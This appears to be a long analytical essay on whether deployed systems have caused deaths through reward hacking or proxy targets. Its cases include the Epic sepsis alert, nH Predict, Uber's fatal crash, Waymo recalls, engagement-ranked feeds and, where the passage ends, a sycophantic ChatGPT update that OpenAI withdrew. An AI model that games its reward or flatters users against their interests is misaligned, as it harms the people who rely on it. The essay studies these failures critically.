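Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours or days if untreated. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals used. The news site STAT reported in 2021 that the alert's inputs included orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the order helps the software predict sepsis but makes the prediction less useful. Labels can also depend on what doctors noticed. If the training data identifies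 sepsis from the diagnosis codes in hospital bills, a case that every doctor missed counts as a patient without sepsis.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the Epic alert on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The system raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 183 of those patients, or 7 percent, got an alert when they had not received antibiotics in time, and this is the group such a system is meant to help. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues studied the timing of the predictions in 77,582 stays at the same university. The AUC was 0.62 for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the model did about as well as chance before doctors had started to act on their own suspicions.

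This is the clearest case of shortcut learning in a deployed medical system, but it is hard to estimate how many deaths it caused, if any. If both the doctor and the software missed a patient, the doctor would have missed that patient without the software too. Under the causal test, the death could still count if an alert that worked as intended would probably have saved the patient, but it isn't clear that anyone could have built one from the same records. The alert could also have done harm directly, by reassuring staff or by wearing them out with false alarms. Some deaths are plausible, but none is documented, and neither study tried to measure deaths from these causes.

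### Learning treatments from old records

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) went beyond prediction with the "AI Clinician", a reinforcement learning system that recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 dose combinations. The reward was positive if the patient was alive after 90 days and negative if not, which is about as close to the true objective as a medical score gets.

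The system learned from the records of about 17,000 past admissions, in which doctors had chosen every dose. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that its policy would on average have done better than the doctors, and reported that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the system's recommendations.

That comparison has the same weakness as the asthma data. Doctors give large doses of vasopressors to patients who are failing, and many of those patients die regardless of treatment. If the records leave out some of what the doctor saw, large doses will look more dangerous than they are, and a policy that withholds them will look better than it is. The patients whose treatment matched the recommendations may simply have been easier to treat.

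There is also much less evidence than the number of patients suggests. To judge a new policy from old records, researchers typically give the most weight to patients whose doctors did what the policy would have done. If a doctor agrees with the policy half the time, the chance of agreeing on all 18 decisions over three days is 1 in 262,144, so there would probably not be a single complete match among 17,000 patients. Statistical methods can use partial matches, but they require more assumptions. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman et al., 2019) made both criticisms and urged researchers to check how many patients an estimate is based on.

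The AI Clinician had a good reward but a poor way of learning what would earn it. The study did not establish whether the system's policy was better than the doctors' or had exploited gaps in the records. Neither this study nor the simulated glucose experiment used AI to treat patients, so no deaths can be attributed to them.

### Algorithms and nursing care in court

The cases that name people who died are about insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private versions of Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. They pay for nursing care after a hospital stay only while it is medically necessary. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, manages this care through its subsidiary naviHealth, which uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay. The estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023, and other patients joined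 the case in 2024.

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict model in place of doctors to end coverage early. The plaintiffs say managers set targets to keep nursing stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. They also allege that the company knew the model had a 90 percent error rate.

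The 90 percent figure is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not the model's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, a figure that comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. If both figures were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A high reversal rate is still a bad sign, but we can't work out from it how often nH Predict was wrong about a patient.

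UnitedHealth Group replied in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that nH Predict helps staff, patients and families plan for discharge, and that naviHealth does not use it to deny care. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are licensed health professionals such as nurses or physical therapists, can approve coverage, but only physicians can refuse it. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, it denied the allegations about targets, discipline and error rates.

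UnitedHealth accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient should stay, but says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. Using it this way could matter even if a physician makes every refusal, because a patient reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage 11 days earlier than one first reviewed on day 25.

A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. But UnitedHealth handed management of this care to naviHealth when it adopted nH Predict, so new managers, new rules or the software could have caused the increase.

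The reported deaths differ in how well they fit the causal test. Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, broke a leg and ankle in 2022. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) reports that after UnitedHealth ended his coverage, his care cost $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died the following July. Dale Tetzloff, who had had a stroke, lost coverage after 20 days in a nursing facility and spent 10 months in assisted living, at about $7,000 a month, before he died. The denials cost both families money, but because both men continued to receive some kind of care, it is much harder to show that the denials shortened either man's life.

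Jackie Martin's case is more troubling. He died at home five days after UnitedHealth cut off his nursing home coverage, according to The Guardian's *'It's a money game to them'* (2025). If he needed skilled care that he could not get at home, losing coverage may have contributed to his death. But people who have just left a nursing home are often very ill, so the timing alone can't show that he would otherwise have lived. It also doesn't show that nH Predict affected the decision to end his coverage.

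Even if a denial did cause a death, reward hacking might not be the reason. If nH Predict learned from past stays, its label was how long similar patients had stayed, which depends on what insurers would pay for as well as what patients needed. Length of stay would then be a proxy, like health spending. The alleged 1 percent target is different because punishing staff for departing from a forecast turns it into a quota, and any resulting harm comes from people using the software to meet a metric.

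The lawsuit will probably not settle any of this. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs base their damages on premiums they say they overpaid, a theory the parties argued over in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). Either side could therefore win without the court deciding whether anyone died from a denial.

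A similar case against Humana, another large insurer, is at about the same stage. Bloomberg Law's *AI Class Action Against Humana Gets Federal Judge's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a judge allowed claims of fraud and breach of contract to proceed in August 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 15 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class of patients, and Humana until 13 January 2027 to respond. In the UnitedHealth case, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to make the same request in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, and expects the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

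Before then, UnitedHealth has to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who make recommendations about care. Those documents could show whether the 1 percent target existed. The March order excused the company from producing the program's data, rules and source code, which an investigator would need to find out what the developers trained the program to predict.

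## Automated vehicles that trade safety against comfort and progress

Car crashes tend to leave better records than insurance denials do. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber gave the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) a log of how the software had classified her and what it did in the last few seconds before the crash. The log makes her death one of the best cases for asking whether a machine gamed its objective or people gave it a bad one.

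### What a driving system weighs

Automated driving software constantly chooses between possible paths and speeds. A common method is to give each option a cost, by adding up numbers for delay, harsh braking, collision risk and so on, and to choose the option with the lowest total. A system that uses reinforcement learning has a reward instead, but Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that a cost is a reward multiplied by −1. Either way, the numbers determine how much safety the system will trade for other things people want from a trip.

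An automated car has to trade some safety for progress, because a car that accepted no risk would never move. False alarms make it harder to choose how much risk to accept. A car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag may hurt its passengers or get hit from behind, while one that waits to brake until it is certain of a real obstacle may hit a pedestrian.

Engineers can write a bad trade-off between safety and other goals into the reward from which a system learns, or set one by hand, for instance in a rule about when the car may brake hard. The trade-off can also come from the targets that a company gives its engineers, without appearing in the code. California requires companies to report how far their test cars travel between "disengagements", when the automation switches off or the human safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that disengagements often prevent collisions,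 so safety drivers who take over less readily can increase this distance while the cars crash more often.

### Rewards that favour a crash over staying parked

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Nine of the ten included enough detail to calculate how the reward would score particular trips. The first test compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine rewards gave the trip that ended in a crash a higher score.

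The second test asked how often a car could crash before its reward favoured staying parked. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and p the fraction of trips that succeed, with the rest ending in a crash halfway. Driving and staying parked score equally when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

At that point there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The car covers (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × d kilometres per crash, where d is the length of a full trip and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip before the crash.

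Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 10 points per kilometre, a crash loses 250 points, and a parked car scores zero. A successful trip is worth 100 points and a crash halfway is worth 50 − 250 = −200, so two successes cancel out one crash. A car therefore outscores a parked one if it crashes less than once every 25 kilometres. Raising that threshold to a million kilometres would take a penalty of 10 million points. With a penalty below 50 points, even a trip that is certain to end in a crash halfway scores higher than staying parked.

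Knox and colleagues compared the break-even rates with estimates of how often American drivers have collisions that police record. None of the nine rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (The teenager's rate is itself a rough estimate, which multiplies the crash rate for that age group by 37.)

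The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest. All nine rewards came from research papers, not commercial cars, and one was for a racing video game. A low crash penalty also doesn't by itself make a car crash. If arriving safely earns more than crashing, an agent that can avoid a crash without losing time or comfort will learn to do so. The penalty matters when safer driving is slower or less comfortable, as it was for the delivery van, and then an agent trained on a reward like these would crash far too often.

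A low crash penalty can help early in training, when an agent crashes constantly and may learn to stay parked if each crash brings a large penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with an agent that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, as well as its results. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. This may be why the review found no catastrophic loopholes, since the researchers would have noticed a car that drove in circles. But trial and error can only correct a reward for situations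 that come up in testing.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every consequence of driving in money, so that engineers don't have to invent weights. The US Department of Transportation already valued preventing a death at $11.6 million in 2020. People can see and dispute a dollar figure more easily than a penalty of 250 points.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at about 10 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a modified Volvo SUV approached at about 45 miles per hour. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to log data in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

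| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
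| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Too late to steer around it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow down gradually |

Each time the software reclassified the object, it discarded its record of where the object had been, so it kept treating a woman steadily crossing the road as something that had just appeared. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered them and Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. These faults used up 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds.

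The trade-off between safety and comfort then affected the car's braking. Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard and look for another path, or so that the operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it included the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

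After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gently, even when braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

The braking limits probably mattered as much as the delay. The software let braking increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching its maximum of 7 metres per second squared would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had only 1.2 seconds left before impact. If Uber had removed the delay and allowed braking in unavoidable crashes but kept both limits, a rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 miles per hour, instead of 39. The SUV could brake about 30 percent harder than the software allowed.

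Volvo had also fitted the SUV with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The SUV avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, so the conflict was fixable.

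The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up with about one second left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Raji and Dobbe give Uber's "inadequate safety culture" as the official cause, but the NTSB identified it as the source of several contributing failures.

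One of those failures was poor supervision. Uber's test cars carried two people until autumn 2017, when the company cut this to one, partly to run more cars. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked the video from the camera facing this operator. The NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation gets more reliable.

### Specification gaming or a bad trade?

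One could describe the crash as specification gaming. Uber's written rules called for smooth driving and no sudden reactions to uncertain hazards, and the car followed those rules exactly but failed to achieve their purpose. The fact that people wrote the rules doesn't rule out this description, because people also write most faulty rewards.

The case against calling the Uber crash reward hacking is stronger. OpenAI's boat learned in training to circle in a lagoon, which the researchers had not planned, whereas Uber's engineers chose the delay themselves and knew that the car would not brake during it. They were relying on the operator. Most of the lost time came from ordinary errors, since nothing suggests that mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle improved the software's score.

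The causal question is easy to answer, because when Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from six months later, the car began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. But the public record doesn't show that training or search raised any score by delaying the brakes, so the case fails the second and third questions. Herzberg's death resulted from a bad tradeoff made by people and from several malfunctions. The case would look more like proxy failure if it turned out that the engineers had tuned the delay to reduce a count of false alarms or rough rides.

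Reducing unnecessary hard braking also had a safety benefit, because such braking can cause crashes. Other drivers had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months, though the NTSB does not link those crashes to false alarms. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", but it criticized Uber for combining the delay with not braking when a crash was unavoidable, and for removing Volvo's system without fully replacing it. Uber later dropped the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

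### Breaking a rule to keep moving

Tesla made a similar choice when it designed its software to roll slowly through some stop signs, and it recalled cars with that software in 2022. Other cases are harder to interpret because nobody has published the reason for the behaviour.

Many of the recent cases involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymos had passed stopped buses 19 times, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and asked the company to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused to suspend service but agreed to a recall, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix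 illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company said it had already fixed the software.

The incidents continued. In January 2026 a Waymo in Austin sent a prompt about a stopped bus to a remote worker in Michigan, who answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB found that six vehicles in all passed the bus, and there was no crash. In November the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents occurred after Waymo reported finishing the repair (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus tickets since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

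The regulator describes a car that slows or stops for the bus and then passes it. Software might do this because it gives too much weight to progress or because it misreads the bus's signals. In the January case, the car moved just after a person gave an answer. Without Waymo's planning data, the cause should count as unknown.

A second group of incidents happened on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis because they might enter closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to overtake police cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto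 the shoulder. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and the company suspended freeway trips everywhere else.

Waymo then issued two recalls on the same day, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one was for entering closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times between 1 October and 9 November without a collision or injury. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, which gives up progress for safety. The other recall was for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand, and Waymo had not yet found a remedy for it.

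Of the incidents on this list, overtaking a police roadblock looks most like an excessive preference for progress. It could also be a perception failure, because overtaking would have been a normal response if the software had misclassified the police cars as slow traffic.

### A fault in a car that saves lives

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. This is the company's own figure, and it depends on which crashes count as serious and whether the human drivers were using similar roads. But even a much smaller reduction would prevent many injuries.

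A car this safe can still give up too much safety for comfort or progress. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes and robotaxis have five, two of them because the software puts too much weight on progress. The robotaxis have prevented 95 serious crashes compared with human drivers, but the fault has caused two that the same robotaxis would have avoided with repaired software.

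Whether the fault counts as reward hacking also depends on the comparison. It clearly does not under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition if the base policy is ordinary human driving. But the causal test compares the car with a repaired one, so a death in either of the two crashes could still count as caused by reward hacking. Doing better than human drivers is a reason to keep the robotaxis on the road, but they are still worth fixing if a repaired car would be safer.

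Crash rates are a poor way to find this kind of fault, because passing a stopped school bus rarely causes a collision. Austin's school district found the problem by counting illegal passes.

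## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

A social media feed rarely makes errors that anyone could count the way Austin's school district could count illegal passes. Almost any single post is harmless, and any damage builds up over thousands of them. There is good evidence that ranking posts by engagement, meaning clicks, comments, viewing time and other reactions, promotes material that users say they don't want. Investigators have also connected feeds with mass killings in Myanmar and the death of a British schoolgirl, but the evidence that ranking caused those deaths is much weaker.

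### How software ranks a feed

When someone opens an app, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts how that person would react to each one. It gives each post a score,

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Each p is the predicted chance of one reaction, such as a like or a reply, and each w is the weight that the company gives to that reaction. Predicted viewing time can enter the sum in the same way.

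In 2023 Twitter, now X, published the weights it used to rank posts. A like was worth 0.5, a reply 13.5, and an objection (a block, a mute or a request to see less) −74. A holiday photo with a 10 percent chance of a like, a 0.2 percent chance of a reply and no chance of an objection would score 0.077. An insulting political post with a 2 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent chance of a reply and a 0.1 percent chance of an objection would score 0.206. The political post would rank above the photo, even though five times as many people would like the photo, because an angry reply counted as much as a friendly one. It would drop below the photo only if more than about one reader in 365 objected.

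According to Twitter's documentation, engineers first set the weights so that each reaction contributed about equally, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Companies usually make such adjustments by giving some users new weights, leaving the rest on the old ones, and comparing how often each group comes back. If arguments draw replies and replies bring people back, a series of these tests can produce an angrier feed even if no one at the company wants one.

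Ranking posts by viewing time creates a different danger. A depressed teenager may linger on posts about self-harm, and unless designers make an exception, the software will treat the lingering as interest and show more such posts. Like the health-spending algorithm, it may accurately predict the wrong thing.

### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mostly between friends and family, over passive viewing. It said the change would be good for users' well-being, but internal documents described in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) showed that staff were also worried about a decline in comments and other activity. Under the new ranking, a like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five,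 and a substantial comment 30.

Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties also adapted to Facebook's new ranking. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted the party's posts from half negative to 80 percent negative. The harm therefore came partly from software optimizing for a metric and partly from people adapting to the same metric.

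Staff proposed removing a part of the formula that boosted posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook made this change for civic and health posts, but according to the documents, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not want to extend it if it would reduce engagement much. Facebook now knew about the side effect, so keeping the formula was more like Uber's decision to delay braking than the boat's unexpected discovery of the lagoon.

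The clearest internal evidence is about the "angry" emoji, which for a time counted five times as much as a like in Facebook's ranking. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in the Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook cut the emoji's weight to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. Facebook responded to the wider criticism that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true of the United States, but ranking could still have made the divisions worse.

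### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar (2018) called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

The UN fact-finding mission on Myanmar documented widespread hate speech against the Rohingya on Facebook, some of it from officials, and called the company's response slow and ineffective. It could establish little about Facebook's feed ranking, and it regretted that the company had not provided data on how hate speech spread in the country. The mission wrote that the extent to which posts had led to violence still needed an independent and thorough examination. News reports often quote its chairman's earlier remark that social media had played a "determining role", which goes further than the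 report's findings.

In *The Social Atrocity*, Amnesty International (2022) went further, concluding that Facebook's algorithms had "proactively amplified" hatred of the Rohingya and that its owner, Meta, had substantially contributed to the abuses. Amnesty's evidence included interviews with refugees and leaked company research, such as a 2016 finding that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. The company research makes amplification in Myanmar likely, because Facebook used the same kind of ranking there. But this general research doesn't show how much of the hatred people saw in 2017 came from ranking and how much came from pages they already followed. The 2018 change to the formula came too late to have contributed to the 2017 massacres.

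It is harder still to show that the feed caused the deaths. Soldiers did much of the killing, in operations that the UN mission thought army leaders had planned. Military personnel also ran a covert propaganda campaign on Facebook, which was misuse of the platform. With a less inflammatory feed, more people might have defended the Rohingya, but it is hard to show that this would have stopped the army.

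An earlier and much smaller episode fits better. In 2014, after a false rape accusation spread on Facebook, riots broke out in Mandalay and two people died. McLaughlin (2018) reports in Wired's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* that calm returned after the authorities blocked the site. That suggests Facebook contributed to the violence, though a rumour this inflammatory could have spread through ordinary sharing without ranking.

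### Molly Russell and Nylah Anderson

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. According to evidence at the 2022 inquest, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 of which concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. The coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of such material, some of which she had not asked for. Pinterest had emailed her suggestions for posts about depression. Walker concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, which had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

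No other official finding connects a feed's recommendations so directly with a death. But a "more than minimal" contribution is a lower bar than showing that the death probably would not have happened otherwise. The inquest also didn't separate posts that Molly looked for from posts that the software chose, and a better ranking would have removed only some of these posts. Elizabeth Lagone, a Meta executive, told the inquest that most of the posts lawyers showed her were safe for children, and apologised for some that broke Instagram's rules. Judson Hoffman of Pinterest accepted that its site had not been safe when Molly used it.

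The causes of 10-year-old Nylah Anderson's death may be simpler. Daily Journal's *Beyond the warning label* recounts that TikTok's algorithm put videos of a dangerous challenge on her "For You" page, the app's recommended feed. If she copied a video she hadn't looked for and wouldn't otherwise have seen, the recommendation passes the causal test. A US appeals court let her mother's lawsuit proceed in 2024, but at that stage the court had to assume the allegations were true. It is also still unproven that the videos reached her because the software predicted they would hold her attention.

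### What happens when researchers change the ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of ranking in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, whose browsers collected the top ten posts from their ranked feed and the ten they would have seen in chronological order. The users then rated the posts. Among political posts, 62 percent of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward the other political side, compared with 38 percent in the chronological feed.

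Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but not its political posts, which also made them feel worse about their political opponents. This fits the pattern in the third question, because the score rose while the service got worse at giving people the political posts they wanted. Ranking posts by what users said they wanted reduced anger and hostility, but it may have made the feed more of an echo chamber.

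A much larger experiment found little effect on people's opinions. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a study, run with Meta, of 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users, some of whom were given chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. Users with chronological feeds spent less time on the apps, and on Facebook they saw about half as much uncivil content. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and dislike of the other side did not change significantly. Meta said the results added to the evidence that its platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarization.

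The two studies mostly agree about what ranking does to a feed, but they differ in what they measured next. The three-month experiment may have been too short to undo years of use, and users' friends kept their old feeds. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment, so its ordinary ranking might have looked worse. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) did find an effect on attitudes. For ten days, the researchers moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people, and feelings toward the other party shifted by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

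None of these experiments could have shown whether feed ranking causes rare deaths. If a feed caused one death per 100,000 users, a group of 23,391 people would have about a 79 percent chance of including none. The studies also recruited adults, who are not the people most at risk, and asked them about politics. A small average effect on adults' opinions is therefore weak evidence that ranking is safe for a depressed 14-year-old.

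### The 2026 trials and the Meta settlement

The first jury to decide whether social media had harmed a young user was told to ignore the content of the posts she had seen. The plaintiff, identified by the court as K.G.M., said she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers blamed design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Fortune (2026). Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what users publish, which gave the lawyers a legal reason to leave out the posts.

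On 25 March the Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent and blamed them for the plaintiff's depression and anxiety. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 percent (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Good Morning America reported that ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question.

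Judge Carolyn Kuhl upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Meta's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, repeating that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app" (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). Google said it would appeal too.

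The verdict supports the claim that features tuned for engagement can hurt someone. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering leader, told Scientific American for *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* that the company designed endless scrolling and autoplay to increase the time people spent, and chose notifications for how well they brought people back. Time spent and return visits are specific scores, and choosing notifications by their results is a form of tuning. But the verdict provides almost no evidence about ranking. Meta had asked for separate rulings on 20 injuries, features and warnings, including the claims about recommended content, and the Los Angeles Superior Court (2026) refused to divide the case that way. Setting content aside also removed what mattered most in Molly Russell's case, the particular posts that the software picked.

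The scientific evidence on causation also had limits. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) reports that Kuhl let ten of the plaintiffs' experts testify in 2025 but found that many of the studies they relied on were correlational. Unhappy teenagers may use social media more, so a correlation alone can't show that social media made them unhappy.

Other test cases settled before a jury reached a verdict. Meta settled with a Kentucky school district in May, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had done so, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Meta settled again during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, which ended when Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled with two plaintiffs.

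The states' case went furthest toward changing the product. Their trial against Meta opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August and stopped eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The states had alleged that Meta designed features to drive compulsive use and misled the public about the risks. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, and the federal judge quickly approved the deal. Florida and New Mexico did not join the settlement, and New Mexico had already won at trial against Meta (Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*). The maximum payment averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

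Most terms of Meta's settlement limit when and how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide like counts from them and silence notifications at night and during school hours. Only one term addresses ranking, by giving teenagers the option of a feed that isn't personalised. Teenagers who don't choose that option keep the ranked feed but can use it for less time.

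Meta argues that teenagers who face restrictions on one app move to another, and has urged TikTok and YouTube to accept the same rules. If they do, the daily limit on Meta's apps will drop to one hour. An independent auditor will oversee compliance, but checking that the limits work as promised does not show whether fewer teenagers come to harm.

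## Chatbots trained on user approval

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so training it on user approval can affect every sentence it writes to a lonely or desperate user. The main danger is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of truth or their interests.

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it because it was too sycophantic, and then explained how the training had gone wrong. This is one of the best-documented cases of reward hacking in a widely used product. Families have also sued OpenAI over the deaths of people who confided in ChatGPT, but there is much less evidence that training for approval caused those deaths.

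### From ratings to rewards

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's judgments of its replies. In a common method, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second piece of software that gives each reply a score r̃. They set the scores so that the chance of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

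P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r̃(A) − r̃(B)))).

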